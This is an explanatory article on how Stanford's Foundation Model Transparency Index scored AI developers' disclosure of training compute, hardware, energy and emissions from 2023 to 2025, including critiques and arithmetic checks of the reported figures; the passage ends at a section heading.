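# Compute disclosure in Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2023 to 2025

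## How the index scores disclosure of compute, hardware and energy

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a periodic assessment of how much AI developers publish about their main foundation models, which are general-purpose systems trained on very large amounts of data and adapted to many uses. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) runs the index with researchers at Princeton, MIT and other universities. Its three editions came out in October 2023 (v1.0), May 2024 (v1.1) and December 2025. In each edition, the index team scores developers on one flagship model each, using 100 yes-or-no criteria called indicators. A developer earns one point for each indicator if the team judges its disclosure sufficient.

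A few indicators cover the computation used to build a model (compute), the hardware that performs it, and the resulting energy use and emissions. A developer's compute score is the share of these indicators it satisfies. The average was 17% in October 2023, 51% in May 2024 and 26% in December 2025. The index team rewrote its criteria before the 2025 edition, so the fall from 51% to 26% reflects both what developers disclosed and how the team scored it.

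Researchers usually measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single arithmetic step. Outsiders want the totals partly because compute is a large share of a model's cost, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argues that almost nobody except the developer can work out that cost. Compute also drives energy use and carbon emissions. Regulators have begun to write it into law. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOPs, and imposes extra duties as a result.

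When developers don't disclose training compute, outsiders estimate it by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, each chip's peak speed, and the fraction of that peak it reached. For example, a thousand chips with a peak of 3 × 10^14 FLOPs per second, running for 30 days at 40% of peak, perform about 3 × 10^23 FLOPs. The fraction is often a guess, and raising it from 30% to 50% raises the estimate from 2.3 × 10^23 to 3.9 × 10^23. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, used this method to estimate OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOPs, a figure it labels low-precision. Often the inputs aren't public either. Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, looked at the 4,000 most downloaded models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and found no public information about the training chips for more than 40%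 of them.

### Seven indicators, then nine

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2023) defined seven compute indicators, each with a note on what earns the point. The 2024 edition kept the same indicators and scoring thresholds. The 2025 edition has nine compute indicators.

| October 2023 and May 2024 | What earned the point | December 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
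| Compute usage | Total in FLOPs or another suitable unit, to one significant figure | Compute usage for final training run | Reworded, narrower scope |
| – | – | Compute usage including R&D | New |
| Development duration | Weeks, days or hours, to one significant figure | Development duration for final training run | Carried over, scope added to name |
| Compute hardware | Type and number of chips used for this model, the number to one significant figure | Compute hardware for final training run | Carried over, scope added to name |
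| Hardware owner | The owner's name, or a reasonable account of the split among several owners | Compute provider | Reworded |
| Energy usage | Megawatt-hours or another suitable unit, to one significant figure | Energy usage for final training run | Carried over, scope added to name |
| Carbon emissions | Tonnes of carbon dioxide, to one significant figure | Carbon emissions for final training run | Carried over, scope added to name |
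| Broader environmental impact | A meaningful discussion, even an incomplete one, of effects such as water or metal use | – | Dropped |
| – | – | Water usage for final training run | New |
| – | – | Internal compute allocation (how the developer divides compute among its teams) | New |

The requirement of one significant figure is lenient. A developer that reports 5 × 10^25 FLOPs meets it whether the true number is 4.6 × 10^25 or 5.4 × 10^25. The original notes were stricter about scope. A developer could report compute, energy or emissions for one run or for the whole project, but had to make clear which.

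The 2025 indicators separate the final training run, which produces the released model, from the experiments that came before it. Those experiments can use more compute than the final run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, each spent most of their research and development compute money outside the final runs. The compute provider is the organisation whose machines trained the model, which may be a cloud company, a national supercomputing centre or the developer itself. Emissions figures are usually in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (tCO2eq), a unit that converts other greenhouse gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect.

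A single point for disclosure adds about 14 percentage points to a compute score when there are seven indicators, and about 11 when there are nine.

### How one disclosure becomes a point

In the 2023 edition, for example, the compute hardware indicator for Hugging Face was scored on BLOOMZ, which the index team treated as the company's flagship model. BLOOMZ is a language model from BigScience, an open research collaboration that Hugging Face led.

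To earn the point, a developer had to publish the type and number of chips used to train the specific model, usually GPUs (graphics processors) or TPUs, Google's equivalent. Giving the type without the number was not enough, nor was naming the chips the company generally uses. Under that wording, a total in GPU-hours (the number of chips multiplied by the hours each ran) would also fall short, since 1,000 chips running for 100 hours and 100 chips running for 1,000 hours give the same total.

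The team first searched for evidence under a fixed protocol, using only what developers had made public by 15 September 2023. Two researchers then scored each indicator independently, recording a 0 or a 1, the source and a written justification. They agreed on 85.2% of the 1,000 pairs of developer and indicator, and settled the rest by discussion. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.67, conventionally considered substantial. This correction is especially important for compute because 58 of the 70 final compute scores that year were zeros, and two careless scorers could have agreed every time by always giving a zero.

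The team then sent each company its scores, with the sources and justifications, and gave it two business weeks to object. Companies could cite only material that was public by the September cut-off. Eight of the ten objected. On average, each of them contested 8.75 scores and gained 1.25 points.

BLOOMZ and Stability AI's image model Stable Diffusion 2 earned the hardware point. The other eight developers scored zero on it, including Meta, whose Llama 2 earned points for duration, hardware owner, energy and carbon. The hardware point was the only one of the seven compute points that BLOOMZ earned, giving it a compute score of 14%. Together, the ten developers earned 12 of 70 possible points, an average of 17%. The team keeps the definitions and individual scores in a public repository, Foundation Model Transparency Index.

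### Explicit disclosure, and the objections of 2023

One rule lowered those scores considerably. Bommasani and colleagues gave a point only if the developer stated the information in its documentation or explicitly pointed to where it was stated. They gave no point for information that readers had to infer, however obvious it was. For example, a developer known to own large data centres would still have to say that it trained the model in them. The effect is clearest in the compute usage indicator, on which all ten developers scored zero in 2023. Several had published enough for an outsider to calculate an estimate or an upper bound, and the team wrote that it was surprised that none gave the total directly.

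BLOOMZ's developers made it by further training an earlier model, BLOOM. Researchers had documented BLOOM's environmental footprint in unusual detail, including the power the machines drew while idle. But the index team gave BLOOMZ no point for broader environmental impact, because nobody had disclosed the impact of the additional training. One model's documentation does not carry over to the next, which Bommasani and colleagues call "documentation transience."

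The index soon drew objections. On 26 October 2023, the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert and three co-authors published a long critique, *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, in his newsletter (Lambert, 2023) and on the blog of EleutherAI, a group that does open AI research. The critics disclosed that they had a stake in the matter, because they had worked on BLOOMZ or belonged to institutions that had.

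Their strongest point about compute concerns the zero that BLOOMZ received on the hardware owner indicator. They wrote that the BLOOMZ paper named the owner and that the model's documentation linked to the paper at the start. If so, the zero looks wrong even by the index's own standard, since a link points to the information. Correcting it would double the BLOOMZ compute score to 29% but raise the average only from 17.1% to 18.6%.

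The index team later granted that its searches might have missed some information. But in a footnote to the next edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) asked whether information amounts to transparency if a systematic, high-effort search fails to find it. That is a fair defence for missing a number buried in a forum thread, but a weaker one for missing a paper linked from the top of the documentation.

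The critics also held that the index suits companies selling access to a hosted model and penalises research projects. They said more than ten of the 100 questions made no sense for BLOOMZ, such as those about market sectors and user numbers. Their own rescoring gave BLOOMZ 87%, which EleutherAI later revised to 85%, while the highest official score for any developer that year was 54. They also complained that releasing a model's weights (its trained parameters) and training data earned only three points. The index team replied that making the weights downloadable helps a model score on six indicators. EleutherAI answered that OpenAI's GPT-4, whose weights are not public, had scored on five of those six. On questions about user data, the team said it would award the point to any developer that states it does not store or sell such data. EleutherAI thought it unreasonable to expect researchers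 to disclaim practices that nobody suspects them of.

Much of this argument does not apply to compute. Every model ran on some hardware for some length of time, so the questions fit a research collaboration as well as a company. Open developers also did not do badly on compute in 2023. Meta and Stability AI, both scored on open-weight models, each got 57%, and no closed developer got above 14%. But one of the critics' objections does apply. Developers who rent cloud machines may never learn how much energy a training run used or how much carbon it emitted, and Lambert and his co-authors argued that asking for these figures implicitly penalises smaller firms. The index team did not change its rules on this point until 2025.

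### From searching to asking

The team's first change was to its source of evidence. For the May 2024 edition, it asked 19 developers for transparency reports addressing each indicator, and 14 supplied one. Bommasani and colleagues gave three reasons for the switch: developers know their own models, so less information would be missed; direct answers leave less room for a scorer's judgment; and the team no longer had to spend effort on an open-ended search.

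The switch also changed what the scores measure. In 2023 a company could only point to what it had already published. In 2024 it could include new information in its report, which the team would then publish. After seeing its first scores, it could add more during several weeks of emails and video calls. Developers disclosed previously unpublished information, including compute figures, on an average of 16.6 indicators. The published reports also record disclosures that the team found useful but insufficient. Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Labs* (2024), the report on the Israeli company's Jurassic-2 model, shows the question, the developer's answer and the threshold side by side.

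In 2025 only seven of the 23 developers the team contacted agreed to report: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer, a firm that builds models for businesses. That was 30%, down from 74% the year before, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The team wrote the reports itself for six others that it thought too important to leave out: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. For these it went back to searching public sources, this time with help from an AI agent. The agent was good at finding scattered material about how people use the models. On the upstream indicators, which include compute, it found almost nothing the researchers had missed and overlooked up to eight items per company that they had found. Wan and colleagues suspect this is because upstream facts sit deep in a few long documents and take close reading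 to find.

The 2025 compute scores rest on two kinds of evidence. Seven companies wrote their own reports, while the other six could only correct drafts. In the published scores, the first group averaged 38% on compute and the second 11%, but the difference in evidence seems to matter less than that gap implies. Without IBM and Writer, which earned every compute point, the remaining five self-reporting companies averaged 13%.

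Company feedback during the 2025 response phase raised developers' total scores across all 100 indicators by an average of 9.71 points, compared with 1.25 points in 2023. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. Some of these gains came from clearer wording and some from new disclosure, but total scores do not show how much came from each.

### When the developer does not have the figure

Since the 2025 edition, a developer can also earn a point by stating that it lacks the information and naming the party that holds it. Wan and colleagues give the example of a company that trains on an external cloud service and depends on the provider for energy and environmental data. They credit the change partly to conversations with companies. The team generally awards the point too when a contract forbids disclosure, provided the developer is clear about the obligation. In Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report*,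 for example, AI21 Labs earned the point for a question about payments for licensed data by citing its contracts, without giving amounts.

In 2023, a developer earned the point for energy usage only if readers could find a figure in megawatt-hours. Under the 2025 rule, a developer can also earn it by naming a company that knows the figure. This is fairer to firms that rent their machines, and regulators and journalists can learn whom to ask next, but a point no longer guarantees that the figure is public.

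## Why compute scores rose between October 2023 and May 2024

The first two editions used the same seven compute indicators and the same thresholds, so new criteria cannot explain the rise from 17% to 51%. The average developer's compute score rose from 1.2 points to 3.6, and that 2.4-point gain was the largest in any area of the index. Data labour had the second-largest gain, much of it from companies stating that they used no outside workers. No developer can claim to use no chips or electricity, so most had to give actual figures on compute.

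Between October 2023 and May 2024, developers also began writing their own reports, some submitted a different model, and the number of developers in the index grew from 10 to 14.

### Scores by developer

The 14 developers assessed in 2024 earned 50 of 98 possible compute points, while those assessed in 2023 earned 12 of 70. The points were unevenly spread in both years.

| Developer | October 2023 | May 2024 |
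|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 0% (Jurassic-2) | 86% (Jurassic-2) |
| OpenAI | 14% (GPT-4) | 14% (GPT-4) |
| Hugging Face and partners | 14% (BLOOMZ) | 100% (StarCoder) |
| IBM | Not scored | 100% (Granite) |
| Writer | Not scored | At least 86% (Palmyra X) |
| Adept | Not scored | At most 14% (Fuyu-8B) |
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Stability AI | 0%, 0%, 14%, 57%, 57% | About 40% on average, together with the newcomers Aleph Alpha, Microsoft and Mistral |
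| Cohere, Inflection | 14%, 0% | Declined to take part |

Bommasani and colleagues report that in 2024 StarCoder, a code-writing model that Hugging Face built with the software company ServiceNow, earned all 32 points for upstream indicators, which include the seven on compute. Adept, an American start-up, earned only one of the 32, so it scored at most one on compute. Writer published figures that meet the threshold on six of the seven compute indicators.

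AI21 Labs, Hugging Face, IBM and Writer together earned more than half of the 50 points. The other ten developers averaged about a third of the available points, still twice the 2023 average.

### How much new disclosure explains

The index team counted information as new if it was not public when the 2024 process began. Bommasani and colleagues list how many companies supplied new information on each compute indicator. AI21 Labs and Writer did so on all six indicators in the list, so the last column gives the count without them.

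| Indicator | Companies with new information | Without AI21 Labs and Writer |
|---|---|---|
| Compute usage | 6 | 4 |
| Development duration | 4 | 2 |
| Energy usage | 4 | 2 |
| Compute hardware | 3 | 1 |
| Hardware owner | 3 | 1 |
| Carbon emissions | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 22 | 10 |

More than half of the new compute disclosures came from two fairly small firms that sell language models to businesses. Total compute was the item most other companies were willing to add.

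By these counts, new disclosure accounts for at most about two-thirds of the rise. If all 22 items earned a point, the 2024 score without them would have been 28 of 98, or 29%, and new disclosure would account for 22 of the 34 percentage points gained. But some of the items probably earned nothing. Across all 100 indicators, developers supplied 233 new pieces of information, which raised the average total by 14.2 points. That is about 199 points over 14 developers, or roughly 0.85 points per piece. At that rate, the compute disclosures would have earned about 19 points and accounted for a little under 60% of the rise.

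At least 11 percentage points of the rise remain, and IBM accounts for about half of them. It earned all seven compute points with material it had already published. Without IBM, the score from previously public information falls from 29% to 23%.

Hugging Face's switch from BLOOMZ to StarCoder may account for the rest of the rise. BLOOMZ scored one compute point and StarCoder scored seven. At least one of the six additional points, for carbon emissions, came from existing documentation, because only AI21 Labs and Writer had new emissions figures. If all six did, removing them lowers the score from old information again, to 16%, slightly below the 2023 average. IBM's arrival and the switch to StarCoder would then explain all of the rise that did not come from new disclosure.

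That leaves little sign that the 2023 search had overlooked many compute figures. It may have overlooked a few, since low-scoring newcomers such as Adept pulled the average down and could hide some of the points recovered. Self-reporting could also lower a score, because in 2023 the team sometimes found qualifying information that the company did not think qualified, whereas in 2024 it accepted a company's answer of "not disclosed".

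The larger effect of self-reporting was to prompt companies to publish. It is hard to know how many would have done so unasked. Some developers told the index team that they took part because customers wanted to know how transparent their products were. AI21 Labs said in *AI21 receives a top score on Stanford University transparency index* that it had made "a concerted effort to document and share more information" in this round, and that this accounted for more than half its points.

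Selection may also have raised the average in two ways. First, five of the 19 companies approached (Cohere, Inflection, 01.AI, Databricks and xAI) did not submit a report. Counting each as a zero, which is a harsh assumption, would lower the compute score to 38%, still more than double the 2023 score. Second, developers chose their own flagship models in 2024. Bommasani and colleagues asked them to weigh resources, capabilities and social impact, but acknowledge that they could not verify the choice and that a company might pick its best-documented model. Microsoft, for example, submitted Phi-2, a small open-weight model.

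### The same model, scored twice

AI21 Labs (Jurassic-2), Meta (Llama 2) and OpenAI (GPT-4) submitted the same models that the team had scored in 2023, so neither a new model nor a new entrant can explain a change in their scores.

AI21 Labs went from zero compute points to six, all based on new information. OpenAI stayed at one compute point, and its total score across the index rose by one point. Its only new disclosure in the index was about detecting machine-generated content. It had released a classifier to do this but later withdrew it because it was not accurate enough. Meta already had four compute points in 2023, so it could add at most three.

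The three companies therefore gained between two and three points on average, close to the 2.4 for the index as a whole, but AI21 Labs accounts for at least two-thirds of the three companies' gain. OpenAI had nothing to add about compute, and the new procedure alone did not raise its score, though this is evidence from only one company.

Some of the new figures are for relatively small training runs. AI21 Labs reported 6.00 × 10^23 FLOPs for Jurassic-2, about one thirty-fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Writer's total for Palmyra X was about one twenty-fifth of that estimate. Both are far below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. The rise in the average shows that several developers were willing to publish compute figures, but it is much weaker evidence about the largest training runs.

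### What the new figures let outsiders check

AI21 Labs and Writer both gave enough detail for an outsider to test one number against another. IBM's older figures provide a comparison.

| | AI21 Labs (Jurassic-2) | Writer (Palmyra X) | IBM (Granite) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 768 A100s and 2,048 TPU v4s | 1,024 A100s | 256 A100s |
| Duration | 8 weeks | 74 days | 2,208 hours |
| GPU-hours, as stated | – | 910,000 | – |
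| Compute | 6.00 × 10^23 FLOPs | 8.2 × 10^23 FLOPs | "120+120 TFLOPs" |
| Energy | 570,000 to 760,000 kWh | 812 MWh (812,000 kWh) | About 153,000 kWh |
| Emissions | 200 to 300 tCO2eq | 207 tCO2eq | 22.2 tCO2eq |

Writer's figures are inconsistent. Bommasani and colleagues list 1,024 chips, 74 days and 910,000 GPU-hours in one sentence, without comment. But 1,024 chips running around the clock for 74 days accumulate 1,024 × 74 × 24 GPU-hours, or about 1.82 million, which is twice the stated total. The calculation below, which is not theirs, uses Writer's other figures and the published specifications of the A100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, to see which total is more likely.

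The implied speed of each chip is the better test. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion FLOPs per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. Dividing 8.2 × 10^23 FLOPs by 1.82 million GPU-hours gives an average of 125 trillion per second for each chip, or 40% of the peak, which is ordinary for a large training run. With 910,000 GPU-hours, the average would be 250 trillion, or 80% of the peak, which is implausibly high. IBM's "120", if it means trillions of FLOPs per second for each A100, is close to the lower speed.

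The energy figure of 812 MWh also supports the longer total of 1.82 million GPU-hours, but less firmly. Spread over those hours, it comes to about 446 watts per chip. That is reasonable, because an A100 draws at most 400 watts and the processors, networking and cooling around it need power too. The shorter total gives 892 watts, which seems far too high for a chip alone. Writer could still have arrived at that figure if it multiplied its hours by the maximum power of whole servers and added something for cooling, since Nvidia rates its own server with eight A100s at up to 6.5 kilowatts, or about 810 watts per chip.

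1.82 million GPU-hours looks right, and 910,000 looks like an error by a factor of two. Half as many chips or half as many days would give almost exactly 910,000. There may be an innocent explanation, such as the cluster being idle for half of the 74 days, but then the reported compute would be hard to believe. Anyone who relied on the 910,000 figure alone and assumed that the chips ran at 40% of peak would estimate 4.1 × 10^23 FLOPs, half of what Writer reported.

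None of this affects Writer's score, because the index team judged only whether a figure was disclosed and precise enough. It did not audit training runs to check whether the figures were accurate.

IBM's compute point is harder to defend because the figure it published does not seem to be a total. Stanford CRFM's *IBM*, the transparency report for Granite, records the disclosure as "240TFLOPs" and awards the point. Taken literally, that is 240 trillion operations, which a single A100 working at 120 trillion per second would finish in two seconds, whereas IBM used 256 A100s for 2,208 hours. The number makes sense only as a speed per chip of 120 trillion operations per second, stated once for each of two stages of training, which would make the total about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOPs, a billion times larger. IBM had published enough information for a reader to calculate this total, but its entry in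 the report did not state it. Withholding the point would have lowered the 2024 average only from 51% to 50%.

Stanford CRFM was also lenient with AI21 Labs, which gave ranges for energy and emissions instead of single figures. The team accepted the energy range as "reasonably precise" even though its first digit could be 5, 6 or 7. The company's report gave emissions as "2-300 tCO2eq", which the team took to mean 200 to 300. Both decisions seem sensible, since a reader learns nearly as much from a range this wide as from a rounded number. The team was stricter about the seventh indicator, broader environmental impact. AI21 Labs mentioned water for cooling and linked to the sustainability pages of its cloud providers, Google and Amazon, but the team wanted a discussion of the impact of training this model.

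AI21 Labs' figures are also puzzling, though not contradictory. If all 2,816 chips had run at peak speed for the full eight weeks, they would have performed about 3.9 × 10^24 FLOPs. The company's stated total is 15% of that. Perhaps the two kinds of chip ran at different times, or the eight weeks included pauses and other work. Without the stated total, an outsider who assumed the chips ran at 40% of peak speed would have estimated about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOPs, more than two and a half times the company's figure.

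## Which developers disclosed more and which less in December 2025

In December 2025, 13 developers together earned 30 of a possible 117 compute points. Wan and colleagues gave full marks to two of them and no points to four.

| Developer and flagship model | Compute score | What earned the points |
|---|---|---|
| IBM (Granite 3.3), Writer (Palmyra X5) | 100% | All nine indicators |
| DeepSeek (DeepSeek-R1) | 44% | Duration, hardware, provider, internal allocation |
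| AI21 Labs (Jamba-1.6) | 22% | Hardware, provider |
| Meta (Llama 4) | 22% | Provider, carbon emissions |
| Alibaba (Qwen 3), Amazon (Nova Premier), Google (Gemini 2.5), xAI (Grok 3) | 11% | Provider |
| Anthropic (Claude 4), Midjourney (V7), Mistral (Medium 3), OpenAI (o3) | 0% | Nothing |

IBM and Writer earned 18 of the 30 points awarded. Nine developers, including IBM and Writer, earned a point for naming their compute provider. (Wan and colleagues mistakenly write "9 of the 14 companies", but they scored 13 companies.) On the remaining eight indicators, the other 11 developers earned 5 of 88 possible points, or 6%.

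Most of them can earn the provider point easily, because Alibaba, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta and xAI train on their own machines and can say so without revealing how many they used or for how long. *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, Stanford HAI's announcement of the results, describes the entire industry as opaque about training compute, which is accurate for 11 of the developers but wrong for two.

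These scores were still the latest on the index's website (Bommasani et al.) in July 2026.

### How much of the fall is real

Three new indicators account for about four percentage points of the fall in the average score from 51% to 26%. Developers earned only 7 of 39 points on these indicators, which cover compute including experiments, water use and internal compute allocation. They earned 23 of 78 points, or 29%, on the six indicators carried over from earlier editions.

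Five companies also left the index, including Hugging Face, which had scored 100% in 2024. The four that joined (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) earned 17% between them. The index team wrote the reports for Anthropic and Mistral, which had written their own in 2024. The table below removes these changes one at a time, using only the six carried-over indicators.

| Developers compared | May 2024 | December 2025 |
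|---|---|---|
| All developers (14, then 13) | 45–57% | 29% |
| The nine scored in both editions | 44–57% | 33% |
| The seven that wrote their own reports both times | 57–62% | 43% |

The 2024 figures are estimates. In the first row, the range depends on how many developers earned the point for broader environmental impact, which the 2025 edition dropped. In the other two rows, the lower figure assumes that Amazon, Anthropic, Google and Meta had only the points they earned in 2023 and that Mistral had none. The higher figure assumes that these five companies matched their group's average of about 40%. The score fell under either assumption, even among companies that answered the questions themselves both times.

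Stricter thresholds explain some of what remains. For compute, energy and emissions, a developer must now describe its method as well as give a number. For duration, it must give both calendar time and hardware hours.

Meta lost the most from this strictness. It answered four different questions with the same figure, 7.38 million GPU-hours on H100s, the Nvidia chip that succeeded the A100. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* awards no point for any of the four answers, twice because the figure is not in FLOPs, once because it does not give calendar time, and once because it does not give the number of chips. Meta also lost the energy point because it stated the power of each chip in watts and not the total energy.

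Llama 2 had earned points for duration and energy in 2023, and the older wording accepted compute in "another suitable unit", so a lenient scorer might have given Meta three more points on the carried-over indicators. That would raise the seven self-reporting companies from 43% to 50%, compared with at least 57% in 2024. Disclosure still declined, but much less than the headline figures suggest.

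For the reports it wrote itself, the index team searched public documents and could have missed some disclosures. An oversight is unlikely to explain Anthropic's zero, because the company discussed its draft with the team. It is harder to rule out for Mistral, which Wan and colleagues do not list among the companies that did so.

### What developers stopped disclosing

By 2025 each developer had a new flagship model and had not published the kinds of figures it gave for the previous one. The developers did not delete the old figures.

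AI21 Labs shows the clearest drop in disclosure. It gave its training compute, energy use and emissions for Jurassic-2 but none of these for Jamba. In its environmental answer, it instead mentioned water for cooling and referred readers to its cloud providers' sustainability programmes, much as it had in its 2024 answer on broader environmental impact. The new rule for developers that lack the data should have made environmental points easier to earn for a company that rents its machines, but AI21 Labs still earned none.

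AI21 Labs kept its point for hardware in 2025 despite giving a vaguer answer. In 2024 it gave the exact number of each type of chip. In 2025 it reported about 1,500 processors, roughly 60% from Nvidia and 40% from Google, with the Nvidia share a mixture of A100s and H100s. The H100 is about three times as fast as the A100 at the arithmetic used in training, so without the proportions an outsider can't work out how much computing power the cluster had.

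Another way to estimate a language model's compute is to multiply its number of parameters by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in its training data, then by six. Outsiders can't do this for Jamba either. Anyone can download the model and count its parameters, but AI21 Labs gave no token count for it, although it had disclosed 1.2 trillion tokens for Jurassic-2.

OpenAI earned its only compute point in 2024 by naming Microsoft Azure as the provider for GPT-4. It did not name a provider for o3. Measurement difficulty probably does not explain the omission, since a company knows whose machines it uses.

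Meta's disclosure is a more mixed case. In 2024 it gave 16,000 A100s as the hardware for Llama 2. For Llama 4 it gave the type of chip and the total GPU-hours, but no number of chips. Its overall score across the 100 indicators fell from 60 to 31. (Wan and colleagues also give the 2025 score as 28 and the fall as 23 points in other passages, but 31 agrees with the 29-point drop on the index's website.)

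Meta and OpenAI both scored zero for compute usage, but Meta's disclosure is far more useful than OpenAI's silence because readers can use it to estimate Llama 4's training compute. Meta scored zero because it left that calculation to the reader. The two versions of Llama 4, Scout and Maverick, each use 17 billion parameters to process a token, and Meta trained them on about 40 trillion and 22 trillion tokens respectively. Multiplying parameters by tokens by six gives about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOPs for Scout and 2.2 × 10^24 for Maverick. Given the GPU-hours Meta reported, the combined total implies that its H100s ran at about 24% of their peak speed, which is plausible.

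Mistral lost the most points on the upstream indicators, which include compute, falling from 15 in 2024 to none in 2025. Its flagship changed from Mistral 7B, an open-weight model, to Medium 3, whose weights are not public. The company also stopped writing its own report. Any of these changes could have contributed to the drop, and the scores don't show which mattered most.

### What IBM, Writer and DeepSeek published

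IBM already had every compute point in 2024, so its compute score could not rise, but its answers improved. It replaced the "240TFLOPs" that had been accepted as a total in 2024 with a proper total and the method used to calculate it. Writer added figures on experiments, water use and how it divides compute among its teams.

The figures below come from Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* and Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report*.

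| | IBM (Granite 3.0 8B) | Writer (Palmyra X5) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 768 H100s | 512 H100s |
| Duration | 120 days | About 4 weeks |
| GPU-hours | 832,102 | 340,000 |
| Compute, final training run | 5.66 × 10^23 FLOPs | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOPs |
| Compute, including experiments | 5.30 × 10^24 FLOPs, for all Granite 3.0 models | 3 × 10^25 FLOPs |
| Energy | 757 MWh | 140 MWh |
| Emissions | 295 tCO2eq | 55 tCO2 |
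| Water | 2.1 million litres | 0.03 million litres |
| Cost of the model | $10 million | $7–8 million |

IBM calculated its total compute by multiplying its GPU-hours by a measured speed. An independent estimate from the model's 8 billion parameters and 12 trillion tokens gives almost the same total, 5.8 × 10^23 FLOPs. The reported duration is less consistent with the GPU-hours. Running 768 chips around the clock for 120 days would take 2.2 million GPU-hours, but IBM reported 832,102, enough for only 45 days. IBM may have paused the run or used fewer chips for much of it.

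The index lists Granite 3.3 as IBM's flagship, but most of IBM's compute answers are for Granite 3.0 8B, an earlier model in the series. In 2023, the index team did not count BLOOM's documentation as disclosure for BLOOMZ. A scorer that strict could refuse seven of IBM's nine points, which would lower the 2025 average from 26% to 20%.

Writer's numbers have a bigger problem, because its compute and GPU-hours do not agree with each other. It calculated its compute from parameters and tokens, and its GPU-hours match 512 chips running for four weeks. But performing 1.2 × 10^24 FLOPs in 340,000 GPU-hours would require each chip to average about 980 trillion FLOPs per second, nearly the H100's peak of about 989 trillion in the usual 16-bit format. At a more ordinary 40% of peak, the run would have needed about 840,000 GPU-hours. Training in an 8-bit format would double the H100's peak, but Writer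 mentions in its answer on duration that it used a mixture of H100s and A100s, and A100s are slower and lack that format.

The problem carries over to the energy figure, which Writer calculated by multiplying its GPU-hours by 0.4 kilowatts per chip, including the data centre's overhead. IBM used 0.7 kilowatts for an H100 and added 30% for overhead. Writer reports twice IBM's compute but less than a fifth of the energy. Applying IBM's method to Writer's GPU-hours would give about 310 MWh, more than double the figure Writer published.

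Both companies also gave a dollar cost for their models, which no other developer in the index did. IBM's $10 million consists of $4 million for data processing and $2 million each for hyperparameter searches (trials of different training settings), the final pre-training run and work after pre-training. At IBM's assumed market rate of $2.25 per H100-hour, the 832,102 hours it reported would cost about $1.9 million, which is consistent with the $2 million it listed for the final run.

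Writer attributed $6 million to compute and about $1.5 million to research and development. Wan and colleagues read this as 80% of the money going to the final run, compared with 20% at IBM, and call the two patterns very different. Writer's compute figures make that reading doubtful. Writer reports that all the work on the model took 3 × 10^25 FLOPs, 25 times as much compute as the final run. Even at the H100's peak 16-bit speed, that total would take more than 8 million GPU-hours and cost about $19 million at IBM's rate, more than twice what Writer says the whole model cost. The compute total is more likely to be wrong than the cost, because it also exceeds Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-4.

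The disclosures are valuable because they let readers find inconsistencies like these, which nobody can do for Claude 4 or o3. The inconsistencies are also a reason not to take a score of 100% as a sign that the figures are accurate.

DeepSeek came third, with four compute points, although the index team wrote the company's report. DeepSeek disclosed how long the final training run took, the hardware, the provider (its own cluster) and how it divided compute among its teams. It did not disclose total compute in FLOPs or anything about energy, carbon or water. The other five developers whose reports the index team wrote earned two compute points in total.

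### Energy, carbon and water

Ten of the 13 developers disclosed nothing about the energy, carbon or water involved in training. The exceptions were IBM, Writer and Meta.

Meta was the only large American technology company to give an environmental figure. It reported that training Llama 4 emitted 1,999 tCO2eq on a location-based measure, which reflects the electricity grids where the machines run. It reported zero on a market-based measure, which accounts for clean energy a company buys. The index team credited the larger figure.

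That figure also implies the energy total for which Meta received no point. Multiplying 7.38 million GPU-hours by 700 watts gives 5,166 MWh, and dividing the emissions by that energy gives 0.387 tonnes per MWh for both Scout and Maverick, very close to the American average of 0.39 that IBM and Writer used. Meta described its 700 watts as adjusted for the efficiency of its data centres, but 700 watts is the chip's rated maximum, so the overhead seems to be missing. Adding IBM's 30% overhead would raise the emissions to about 2,600 tonnes. The emissions figure also leaves out Behemoth, the much larger model that helped train the other two.

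Water figures are even more sensitive to assumptions. IBM used 2.83 litres per kilowatt-hour, measured at its own data centre in April 2025. Writer used 0.2 litres per kilowatt-hour, taken from the literature, and called its result a lower bound. Most of the gap between their totals comes from the difference between these two rates.

Writer's answers weaken a 2023 objection that developers who rent machines cannot reasonably report their environmental impact. Writer rents from Lambda Labs and Amazon. It said its providers had not supplied information about cleaner energy sources, but it produced an estimate from public averages. A rough estimate with a stated method was enough to earn the point, and the other developers could have made one too.

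Some companies have instead published the footprint of an average exchange with a model. Wan and colleagues point out that this figure excludes training, and that nobody can use it to calculate the total impact of use without knowing the number of exchanges.

### The largest models

According to Wan and colleagues, the developers that disclose the least are those whose models probably used the most compute, based on Epoch AI's estimates. The ranking is rough because Epoch AI has to estimate the figures that developers withhold, but the published totals fit the pattern. Only IBM and Writer stated the compute of a final training run in 2025. Writer's figure, the larger of the two, was 1.2 × 10^24 FLOPs, about an eighth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

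## The reasons developers give for withholding compute figures

Developers have said fairly little about why they keep compute figures private. Google gave the fullest explanation in 2025, Anthropic repeated a single sentence, and Amazon gave no reason. Wan and colleagues inferred other explanations from the pattern of scores. Stated and inferred reasons should be considered separately, because readers can test a company's stated reason against its conduct, but an inferred reason may not have influenced the company's decision.

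### What the companies said

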